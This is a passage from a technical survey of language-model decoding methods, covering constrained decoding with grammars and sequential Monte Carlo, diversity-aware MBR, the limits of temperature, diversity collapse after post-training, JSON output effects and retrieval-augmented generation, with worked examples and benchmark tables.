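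Let f_r(s) be the chance that a required token w appears within the next r tokens, starting from state s. Then f_0(s) = 0 and

f_r(s) = Σ_{s′} A(s, s′) × [B(s′, w) + (1 − B(s′, w)) × f_{r−1}(s′)]

where A(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and B(s′, w) is the probability of emitting w there. Either w appears at once, or it has r − 1 more chances. Each round reuses the results of the previous one, so the work grows in proportion to the length, although the number of possible continuations grows exponentially.

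GeLaTo (2023) trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and uses it to estimate the chance that the required words will appear. In the GPT-2 comparison by Tian and colleagues, GeLaTo had the highest coverage, at 99.3%. Its common-sense rating of 2.45 fell between those of the unguided model and BOOST.

Its successor, Ctrl-G, handles any constraint that a finite automaton can check, by combining the automaton's states with those of the hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model would write poor text by itself, but it only estimates the chance of meeting the constraint, while the language model supplies the wording. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Ctrl-G, with a 7-billion-parameter language model and a 2-billion-parameter hidden Markov model, beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under such constraints.

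### Learning from dead ends and from the parser

Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), from Park and colleagues, needs no training in advance. It starts with c(v) at 1 for every valid token, as in masking, and lowers the estimates as it discovers dead ends. In the binary-string example, a single draw of 00000 lowers the estimate for an opening 0 from 1 to its true value of 1/16. But *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp becomes slow when there are many dead ends, because it has to discover each one separately. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output under a full grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries.

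In August 2026, Özgü and colleagues proposed SHIM, a method that estimates c(v) from information masking software already has. To build a mask, the software tracks its position in the grammar and in any unfinished word or symbol. SHIM gives this position and the candidate token to a small statistical model that predicts whether the finished output will be valid. Training the model requires 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and takes at most five minutes, not counting the time to generate those outputs.

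In tests with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas, the average KL divergence from the conditional distribution was 0.165 with masking, 0.351 with ASAp and 0.038 with the simpler full-information version of SHIM. The average times per output were 3.0, 16.6 and 2.5 seconds, respectively. ASAp was limited to 100 samples per grammar because it was slow, which may have hurt its result. SHIM produced a better distribution than masking on three of four SQL tasks and a worse one on the fourth.

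Correcting the mask also matters for speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together. Each token is accepted or replaced by a rule that preserves the large model's distribution exactly. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, proved that when both models use the same mask, this rule preserves the masked distribution, including the distortion the mask causes.

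When Qwen3-8B wrote balanced brackets, the distance between the masked and conditional distributions was 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. This case is extreme because the unconstrained model would have produced a valid string only about once in ten million tries. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

Nie and colleagues also proved that computing c(v) exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Estimates need to be especially accurate when valid endings are rare. If the average chance of a valid ending is 1%, an estimate off by at most 0.1 percentage points keeps the next-token distribution within 0.11 of the exact one, but the theorem gives no guarantee if the estimate can be off by 0.5 points.

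Looking one token ahead took little computation but was unreliable. It reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359 for a toy model writing brackets, but increased it for some JSON formats. Writing eight trial continuations for each candidate token reduced the toy model's distance to 0.018, but required about 86 runs of the model per token.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

All these guides can be wrong, and a decoder that follows a single text can't recover from a bad early choice. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several unfinished texts, called particles, and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with copies of the better ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed the method as a way to enforce constraints on language models. In the version by Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language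 Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, every particle starts with weight 1, and each round has three steps:

1. Extend each particle with a token drawn from the masked distribution.
2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the model gave to valid tokens before masking. Also multiply by any change in the score from an outside check, such as running the program written so far.
3. Draw a new set of particles with replacement, in proportion to the weights, and give each the average weight.

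The table shows one round with four unfinished SQL queries. The outside check gives a query 1 if all its columns belong to the database table it uses, and 0 if not.

| Particle | Old weight | Probability on valid tokens | Check | New weight | Chance per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 56% |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 38% |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| D | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

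Four draws might give A, A, B and B, each with a weight of 1.6/4 = 0.4. The two copies of A can then continue differently. C loses most of its weight because the model had put 90% of its probability on tokens that the grammar forbids. Masking alone would have rescaled the remaining 10% and lost this information. In practice the decoder resamples only when the weights become very uneven.

With enough particles, the results approach the target distribution g. The method can also use checks that are too slow for masking, because it runs them once per particle instead of once for every token in the vocabulary.

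Loula and colleagues tested four tasks with ten particles, using Llama 3.1 8B for three of them and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for data-science code. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for molecules, where the score measures how drug-like they are, out of 100.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data-science code | SQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
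| Masking | 8.6 | 18.9 | – | 55.9 |
| Masking, outside check at the end | 28.9 | 39.2 | – | 58.1 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, grammar only | 40.1 | 20.5 | – | 59.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, grammar and check | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

The source of the gain differs between tasks. For planning goals, nearly all the gain came from the grammar and resampling, and the outside check (a simulation of the known plan) added little. For molecules, checking during generation worked much better than checking only at the end. For SQL, the check uses only the database structure, which is already in the prompt.

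The data-science check runs the unfinished program on the task's own test case and looks for errors. This gives the system information that the model doesn't have, so not all of the rise from 21.3 to 40.7 comes from hidden ability in the model. With the same aid, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.5, higher than the 70-billion-parameter model without it.

The outside checks added an average of 0.3 to 31 milliseconds per token, which Loula and colleagues consider a small overhead. But using ten particles also means generating ten texts, even if the computer can process them together.

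*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of particles needed by improving the extension step. One version uses a mask that also blocks any token after which the output could no longer finish within the length limit. On function calls with 16 particles, this mask raised the share of valid outputs from 95.4% to 100%. Another version adds a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely a valid ending is.

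On SQL with eight particles, accuracy was 67.2% with ordinary masking, 69.0% with the length-aware mask and 69.1% with the hidden Markov model. The length-aware mask therefore gave almost all of the improvement on this task. It made generation about 10% slower than with no constraint, while the hidden Markov model made it 3 to 10 times slower, depending on its size.

### Training a model to work under a mask

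*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to make better choices under a mask. This changes the weights, so it isn't strictly a decoding method, but it addresses the same problem. In the paper's illustration, the model would continue a sentence with "great" or "huge", but the grammar forbids both. Greedy decoding picks "real" from the remaining options, which leads to "real disaster". After training, the model produces "major success".

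For each training input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each output two rewards, neither of which requires a correct answer. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output, which is higher when the output preserves more of the input's information. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and penalizes moving too far from the original model.

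Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. The trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the original models did with greedy masked decoding, using the same amount of computation per output. The 8-billion-parameter model's translation score rose from 61.1 to 75.4 BLEU. But it scored 78.7 on finding names, below the original model's 85.7 with beam search.

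With the smallest model, GrammarRL also beat sampling methods on translation, even though they generated ten times as much text. But the best of those methods did better on classification, scoring 44.2 to GrammarRL's 40.0. GrammarRL needs new training for each new grammar, so it suits a format that many requests share.

### Knowledge in the guide and errors in the reward

A guide can affect the result more than the language model does. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* combines sequential Monte Carlo with a tagger, a program that identifies grammatical structure, to make sentences follow a given structure. Without this guidance, GPT-2 Large scored 12.3 out of 100 for matching the structure and Llama 3 8B scored 35.3. With it, both scored about 93. Because the gap between the models almost disappeared, the high scores probably reflect the tagger and sequential Monte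 Carlo more than either model's command of syntax.

How much knowledge a guide adds depends on how it was built. GeLaTo's hidden Markov model is trained on the language model's own samples, and NADO's word check contains only the list of required words. If GPT-2 writes a better sentence with one of these guides, the knowledge of how to write it probably came from GPT-2. BOOST's scorer uses COMET's database and a program trained on GPT-3.5's labels, so the higher ratings are weaker evidence about GPT-2's own common sense. The same caution applies to *SEM-CTRL*, in which small models constrained by rules about meaning outperformed OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

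If the reward is imperfect, a decoder that optimises it strongly can produce text that scores well but reads badly, as with minimum Bayes risk decoding on a single metric. Suppose the model writes a normal reply with reward 2 in 99.9% of cases and nonsense in the other 0.1%, and the reward model wrongly gives the nonsense a reward of 8. With φ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), a smaller β gives this error more influence, so the nonsense appears in 2% of outputs at β = 2, 29% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.5.

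Tuccio and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on one reward at a time. The direct reward alone favoured generic outputs that omitted information from the input, and the smallest model's classification score fell from 38.4 to 28.8. With the reverse reward alone, the largest model's score for finding names fell from 75.2 to 59.7. Using both rewards beat the original model's greedy decoding in all nine combinations of task and model size, probably because an output that exploits one reward tends to score badly on the other.

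## Diversity, and how far decoding can restore it

Most of the methods described so far return one output. But brainstorming, writing exam questions and simulating survey answers require several different outputs, and minimum Bayes risk decoding works better when its samples vary.

Not every difference between outputs is useful. For the CommonGen words *dog, frisbee, catch, throw*, "A man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it" and "A dog catches the frisbee that its owner throws" describe the same scene in different words. "Two girls throw a frisbee while a dog tries to catch it" describes another scene, so the meaning varies too. "A dog throws a frisbee and a man catches it" also has a new meaning, but only because it is wrong. Diversity scores based on similarity rise as much for that mistake as for the new scene.

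### Choosing a set of outputs

The top few results of a beam search are usually near-copies of each other. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues used beam search to generate four captions for one photograph, and all four described a man on a motorcycle on a dirt road.

Diverse beam search (2016) splits the beam into groups that choose their tokens in turn. It lowers the score of any token that an earlier group has chosen at the same position. In the toy model from the first section, the first group continues "The" with "dog" (40%). A penalty of 0.2 on the log-probability of "dog" is enough to make the second group choose "man" (35%).

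Comparing captions position by position can make a trivial change count as a large difference. For the motorcycle photograph, diverse beam search returned both "a man riding a motorcycle on a dirt road" and the same caption without its first word. Dropping "a" shifts every later word by one place, so the two captions don't have the same word in any position.

Jinnai and colleagues instead start from a pool of samples and choose a set of k outputs from it. Their diverse MBR adds up the average utility of each output in the set H, then subtracts a penalty for similarity within the set:

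score(H) = Σ_{h in H} U(h) − (λ/k) × Σ_{h in H} Σ_{h′ in H, h′ ≠ h} u(h, h′)

U(h) is the average utility from ordinary MBR decoding, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method returns the k outputs with the highest average utility.

The four outputs from the section on MBR decoding show the effect. B, C and D are paraphrases, with a utility of 0.8 between any two, and A has a utility of 0.1 with each of them. The expected utilities are 0.37 for A, 0.642 for B, 0.638 for C and 0.63 for D. When k is 2, the penalty is λ times the utility between the two outputs.

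| Set | Sum of expected utilities | Utility between the two | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {B, C} | 1.280 | 0.8 | 1.280 | 0.880 |
| {B, A} | 1.012 | 0.1 | 1.012 | 0.962 |

With no penalty, the method returns B and C, which have the same meaning. With a penalty weight above about 0.38, it returns B and A instead. This is a gain if A is a valid alternative, such as a second reading of an ambiguous sentence. But the formula doesn't distinguish valid alternatives from mistakes, so the penalty can also bring back the kind of outlier that MBR decoding is good at rejecting.

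Their other method, k-medoids MBR, treats the choice as a clustering problem. It picks k of the samples as centres to minimise the total distance from each sample to its nearest centre, where lower utility means greater distance. Ordinary MBR decoding is the case k = 1. If the distance is 1 − u, choosing A and B leaves C and D each 0.2 from B, so the total weighted by probability is 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.088. Choosing B and C leaves A 0.9 from both and D 0.2 from its nearest centre, for a total of 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.31.

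So k-medoids MBR also returns A and B here, but only because A holds 30% of the probability. If A held only 2%, making it a centre instead of C would reduce the total weighted distance by 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 but increase it by 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048, so A would not be chosen. Diverse MBR would still choose A if the penalty were large enough.

Finding the exact best set takes too long for either method, so both use approximations. Diverse MBR, for instance, adds outputs one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most. Both still have to compare every pair of samples. With 128 samples, diverse MBR took two to four times as long as diverse beam search with four outputs.

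Jinnai and colleagues tested the methods on translation, image captioning, question writing, CommonGen and summarisation, using the first 1,000 items of each dataset. In translation, diverse MBR gave more varied sets than diverse beam search or random sampling at the same average BLEU. It also covered a wider range of diversity, because diverse beam search stopped gaining variety at high penalties. On German–English, k-medoids MBR had the best oracle score, meaning its sets contained the translations closest to the human reference.

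On question writing and CommonGen, diverse MBR did better than diverse beam search on distinct-2 and slightly worse on pairwise BLEU. The researchers suspect that diverse beam search varied the length of its outputs more, which pairwise BLEU counts as a difference. They had no human ratings of quality or diversity.

Two details suggest that some of the measured diversity was worthless. For a German headline about "Beautiful Munich" on the island of Hvar, the top four outputs of ordinary MBR were all the same translation. Diverse MBR with a weight of 0.5 gave four different translations, but one began "Pretty Little Liars 2018", the title of an American television series. On CommonGen, Zephyr-7B's sentences contained less than 18% of the required words with every decoding method, so the diversity scores come from sets of sentences that had nearly all failed the task.

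### What temperature can and cannot change

Raising the temperature is a much cheaper way to get varied outputs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved in September 2026 how far it can go. Let q(y) be the model's probability for a whole output y. Temperature T changes it to q_T(y), which is proportional to q(y)^(1/T), so for any two outputs a and b

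log( q_T(a) / q_T(b) ) = (1/T) × log( q(a) / q(b) )

Changing the temperature scales every log-ratio between output probabilities by the same factor. If the model gives output A more probability than output B, it does so at every temperature. An output with zero probability stays at zero, so temperature can only move probability among the outputs the model already supports, from all of it on the most probable output to equal shares for each.

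Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two independent draws are identical, Σ q(y)². One divided by this chance is the effective number of outputs, which equals K when K outputs are equally likely. The table gives probabilities in percent for their example of a model with six possible outputs, with a column added for temperature 1.5.

| Output | Model | Model at T = 1.5 | Target |
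| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 39 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At a temperature of 1.5, the model matches the target's diversity to one decimal place, but its probabilities are still badly wrong. Output 6 should appear in 30% of draws but appears in only 5%. No temperature can fix this, because the model ranks output 6 last and the target ranks it joint first. If outputs 2 to 4 were mistakes, raising the temperature would also have made two of them more common.

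The proof covers temperature applied to whole outputs, but real software applies it one token at a time. Skobelev and colleagues show that raising the temperature this way can reduce diversity. Suppose a model stops immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise produces one of 100 equally likely endings. Two draws match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² × 0.01 = 0.164, which gives about 6.1 effective outputs. A very high temperature raises the probability of stopping immediately to 0.5 and leaves the endings equally likely. The probability of a match rises to 0.253, and the effective number of outputs falls to 4.0.

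For a single token, a higher temperature always raises diversity, but truncation limits how far. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (November 2026) proves that if the decoder keeps only k tokens, the entropy of the next token (in the form based on matching draws) is at most log₂ k bits at any temperature. With k = 2, the toy model can never have more than two effective continuations of "The". Nucleus sampling has no such fixed limit, because raising the temperature before truncation can enlarge the set of tokens kept.

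Few outputs have a probability of exactly zero, but as with MBR decoding, a very improbable answer will rarely appear among the samples.

An experiment on an OLMo model supports the same conclusion as the six-output example. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 1.9 raised the entropy of the model's text to that of its training data, but the text still didn't match the data's distribution.

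### Valid words mixed with invalid ones

A decoder could in principle raise the temperature and cut off the resulting nonsense, but only if good tokens rank above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues tested this condition in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026). They added each candidate token in turn to an unfinished text, let the model complete the text greedily, and had another language model judge whether the result was acceptable. They thus labelled every token they tried as valid or invalid, down to about the 80,000th most probable in one test with Qwen3.5-35B.

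Valid tokens appeared far down the list ranked by probability, mixed with invalid ones. Any rule that keeps the top of the list, including top-k and nucleus sampling, must therefore either lose valid tokens or admit invalid ones. This trade-off remained even when the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each step, knowing which tokens were valid. The trade-off also worsened over the three successive tokens they examined. Larger models did slightly better overall, but when 80% of the kept tokens had to be valid, the share of valid continuations kept was low and didn't rise steadily with model size.

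Small losses at each step multiply. If a strict cut-off removes 30% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about 3% (0.7¹⁰) of the valid outputs are still reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved more generally that the reachable share shrinks exponentially with the number of steps that have the conflict.

They found a separate problem, which is that a few valid tokens get nearly all the probability that goes to valid tokens. The other valid tokens sit in a long tail of mostly invalid ones. When asked for a random city anywhere in the world, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso in Chile. Raising the temperature takes probability away from such an answer, but much of it goes to invalid tokens in the tail and little to other cities.

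These results cover rules that use only the model's own ranking. A decoder given outside information about which answers are valid can restore more diversity. If the answer must be a digit from 0 to 5, a mask can remove everything else, and a very high temperature then makes the six digits almost equally likely. But this method requires a list of the valid answers, which is impossible to write for a short story.

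### Where training removes variety

The narrowness comes largely from post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces this narrowing through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a copy after each stage. The paper compares 13 seven-billion-parameter models on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt.

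Two of the family's lines, Think and Instruct, go through the same three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful outputs. The Think line learns from long worked solutions by two other models, while the Instruct line uses replies from a wider mix of sources. The table shows how diversity of meaning changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

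| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Both lines lost about two thirds of their diversity, but at different stages of training, so the training method alone can't explain the loss. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data as the cause. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model. Retraining that model on more varied sources recovered a median of 40% of the diversity it had lost, which is some evidence that the data matter. A third line, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of its diversity.

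Post-training made the models' stories more alike in meaning, but not in wording. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to 6.9 different ones, and 16 from either finished model were equivalent to about 2.6. An automatic judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

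Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered correctly in 56% of attempts and the Think model in 93%, so many of the base model's outputs differed because they were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among only the correct outputs. On instructions that a program can check, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On short Python problems, only 38% remained, so most of the apparent loss there came from removing mistakes.

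Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering was narrowing the Think models' answers. Switching the reasoning off lowered accuracy by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems but hardly changed the diversity of the answers. The largest recovery in diversity, on story prompts, was small. The researchers conclude that the collapse is in the weights and that changes at generation time alone can't fix it. The experiment strongly supports the claim about reasoning, but the broader claim goes further than this test, which didn't include prompts that ask for several different answers.

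Post-trained models' outputs are sometimes as varied as people's. Skobelev and colleagues asked four small models to answer survey questions as members of particular demographic groups. For three of the models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often (the median for each survey) as answers from two real people in the same group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, gave answers about as varied as people's. On programming problems, both Qwen models wrote programs with more varied structures than people's accepted solutions. This is weaker evidence, because fewer than half of their outputs were valid Python and the comparison left out the rest.

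### Prompts, retraining and restored layers

A user can ask a model for different answers. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2024), in *Improving Diversity of Commonsense Generation by Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-3.5 at temperature 1. In their default prompt, they showed the model ten worked examples and asked for one sensible sentence containing the given words. In the diversified prompt, they asked for several different sentences at once. If any sentence appeared twice, they used a follow-up prompt to show the model what it had written and ask for others. Their full method, in-context diversification, then picks the most varied set of sentences from the results of the default and diversified prompts.

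The table shows the results on CommonGen, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two columns compare the sentences in a set with one another, so lower numbers mean more variety. The last column compares the best sentence in each set with human-written ones.

| Source of the sentences | Overlap in wording | Similarity in meaning | Closeness to human sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default prompt | 72.4 | 93.3 | 70.4 |
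| Diversified prompt | 34.9 | 85.2 | 65.0 |
| In-context diversification | 21.0 | 83.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 17.9 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| People | 17.6 | 67.3 | – |

Prompting closed 94% of the gap between the model and people in diversity of wording, but only 38% of the gap in diversity of meaning. Fine-tuning on human sentences closed both gaps, but it reduced quality more than prompting did and cost about $59, compared with $6 for the prompts. On another task, explaining why a statement makes no sense, prompting closed just over half of the gap in diversity of meaning without lowering the quality score. That score counts only the best sentence in each set, so a set could score well even if its other sentences were bad.

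Newer work also shows that prompts recover part of the variety. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, measured how much stories varied in features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models, variety increased with model size, but after post-training it generally decreased with size. Asking the post-trained models for several different stories in one conversation increased variety, but it remained well below that of the base models.

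Springer and colleagues therefore changed the training. During pretraining, they put a short description before each document, listing details such as its topic and the people in it, so the model learned to produce a wide range of descriptions. During post-training, the model learned to write good replies that fit a description, but they excluded the description itself from the loss to keep that range from narrowing. Given a prompt, the finished model first samples a description and then writes a reply to match. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap with its base model. The method has to begin in pretraining, so it can't fix an existing model.

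*PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares prompting with retraining. The prompting method, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities. The retraining method, also called PRISM, fine-tunes the model on several different good answers to each prompt and adds random noise to the numerical representation of certain special tokens in the input. This is meant to teach the model to give a different answer for each draw of noise. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on story prompts. Higher is better in both columns, and language models judged the quality.

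| Method | Diversity of meaning | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| PRISM without the noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

The prompt alone gave slightly more diversity than PRISM and also raised quality, though PRISM's retraining raised quality further. The comparison somewhat favours PRISM, since its training prompts came from the same two collections as the test prompts. Results from the version without noise suggest that most of PRISM's diversity comes from the varied training answers, and that the noise mainly helps quality. Results for a Llama model followed the same pattern.

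In the survey experiment by Skobelev and colleagues, retraining on roughly 3,000 examples of human answers made all four models give matching answers about as often as people did, to within 10% at the median. Training on fewer examples could make a model worse. Qwen3.5-2B was well calibrated at the start, but early in training its answers matched more than twice as often as people's.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, describe a repair that takes less computation and needs no training. They replaced a block of neighbouring layers in a post-trained model with the same layers from its base model. To choose the block, they asked each hybrid for a random digit or letter from a given range, such as 0 to 5, and measured how much probability it put on valid answers and how evenly it spread that probability. Among the hybrids that put at least 90% as much probability on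 valid answers as the original model, they kept the one with the most even spread. The search took between half an hour and an hour on one GPU, and the block selected for Llama 3.1 8B had six layers.

The hybrids then gave more varied stories, poems, jokes, answers to open questions and solutions to mathematics problems, while quality stayed high. They run at the same speed as the original model, and prompts or sampling rules that increase variety can add to the gain. The method needs the weights of both versions of the model, so users of most commercial systems cannot apply it. Its success supports the view that post-training suppresses much of the base model's variety without erasing it, since the restored layers contain nothing new.

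### What a request for JSON does to the answers

Programs often ask language models to answer in JSON, and the request itself can make the answers more alike. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeated his earlier survey, the One-Word Census, changing only the reply format from a bare word to JSON. In the survey, 44 models each answer 31 short prompts four times. The prompts have many good answers, such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word".

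For "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64% of answers, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The effect was unusually strong for that prompt. Parikh measured how surprising each model's answers were, given the other models' answers, and the average over all 31 prompts fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six models individually showed a statistically significant change, all towards the common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the most, from 2.63 to 1.32 bits.

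In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer stayed the same and usually became even more common. For some individual models, a different answer became the most common. Claude Fable 5, for example, never named cerulean as a colour in the ordinary format but named it every time in JSON.

Similarity between models increased much more than repetition within each model. The number of different answers a model gave, divided by the number of samples, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39 on average. Someone who samples one model many times would therefore notice less change than someone who collects suggestions from many models.

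The main experiment asked for JSON but didn't enforce it, so masking didn't cause the drop in diversity. Parikh also tested enforcement on the 36 models whose providers supported it. For these, the average was 1.79 bits without JSON, 1.56 when the prompt asked for it and 1.53 when the decoder also enforced it. Enforcement probably had so little further effect because the format fixes the brackets and the field name but leaves the word open.

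The effect also depended on the format. XML lowered the average about as much as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no significant effect across the 31 prompts. Putting the answer in plain square brackets made the models slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that training models to call tools, which relies heavily on JSON and XML, accounts for most of the difference. That training can't be the only cause, since YAML and CSV, like JSON and XML, made "serendipity" more common. Each format was tested with only one phrasing of the request, so another phrasing might give different numbers.

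The narrowing matters for programs that collect recommendations, survey answers or ideas. It does no harm in tasks where only one value is right, such as extracting a date or a name from a document, although a format request may affect accuracy in those tasks.

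## Retrieval-assisted generation

Retrieval-assisted generation uses text from outside the model, whereas changing the sampling rule, prompt or format gets different text from the model itself. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the task, then adds them to the prompt or uses them to adjust the next-token probabilities.

Most systems add the retrieved text to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If x is the original prompt, z the retrieved text and y the output, the decoder samples from p(y | x, z) instead of p(y | x). The model can quote z, rewrite it or ignore it, as with any other part of the prompt.

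### Mixing neighbours into the probabilities

A nearest-neighbour language model changes the probabilities directly. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, run a language model once over a text collection and store an entry for every token in it. Each entry pairs the token with a vector, the list of numbers by which the network represents the text before that token. At each step of generation, a program finds the k stored vectors closest to the vector for the text so far. Each of these neighbours votes for its own token, and closer neighbours count for more:

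p_kNN(v | text so far) ∝ Σ_i [v_i = v] × exp(−d_i)

Here v_i is the token stored with neighbour i and d_i is its distance. The square bracket is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The decoder then mixes the votes with the model's own probabilities:

p(v | text so far) = λ × p_kNN(v | text so far) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(v | text so far)

Suppose the text so far is "The dog catches the" and k is 3. The next word is "frisbee" for two neighbours at distance 1 and "ball" for one at distance 2. Their weights are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.135, so "frisbee" gets 84% of the total weight. If the model alone gives "frisbee" 10% and λ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 29%.

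With 1,024 neighbours, the method predicted Wikipedia articles better, lowering perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. The stored text was the model's own training text, so the gain did not come from new information. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens reached a perplexity of 13.73 when it retrieved from a store of 3 billion tokens, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17 without retrieval.

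*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that mixing in a second model, trained until it overfitted the same text, brought no improvement, so simple memorisation may not explain the first result.

Looking up neighbours helps with some tokens and hurts with others. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906. The language model gave the year a probability of 1.6% and the neighbours gave it 40.6%, so a mixture with λ = 0.25 gives it 11%. In a sentence about an actor's role "on the television series The Bill", the neighbours gave the correct word, "on", only 8%, so the same mixture lowers its probability from 46% to 36%.

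### Borrowed scenes in CommonGen

CommonGen's word sets come from captions, so a collection of other captions often contains a sentence with several of the required words. In *An Enhanced Knowledge Injection Model for Commonsense Generation*, Fan, Gong and colleagues (2020) gave such sentences to BART, a pretrained model, and trained it to use them. For 87% of the training examples, the retrieved sentence shared two or three required words with the human-written answer.

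Given the words *ear, feel, pain, pierce*, BART alone wrote a muddled sentence about feeling "the pierce in my neck". The search found a sentence about someone who feels severe pain while trying to pierce his hand. Given that sentence as well, BART wrote "He expresses severe pain as he pierces his ear." BART sensibly replaced the hand with an ear, but the scene and nearly all the wording came from the retrieved sentence. It also left out *feel*.

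*Retrieval Enhanced Model for Commonsense Generation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar system, RE-T5, built on T5-base, a small version of T5. Its simplest search ranks sentences by how many of the required words they contain and adds three of them to the word list. This raised T5-base's SPICE score from 30.8 to 33.6. Extra pretraining and a trained search program brought the score to 34.3. The public leaderboard gave T5-base without retrieval only 22.0, and against that baseline the full system would seem to have gained 12 points instead of 3.5.

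DKMR2, the system in *Metric-guided Distillation* (He, Gong and colleagues, 2022), searched 3.8 million sentences. During training, its ranking program learned to order retrieved sentences by their BLEU scores against the human answers. DKMR2 scored 43.4 on SPICE with BART-base as its generator, while the larger BART-Large scored 30.6 without retrieval, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. DKMR2 also beat *KFCNet* (2021), which searched the same sources and scored 39.2 with BART-Large. These scores therefore partly reflect the quality of the search programs.

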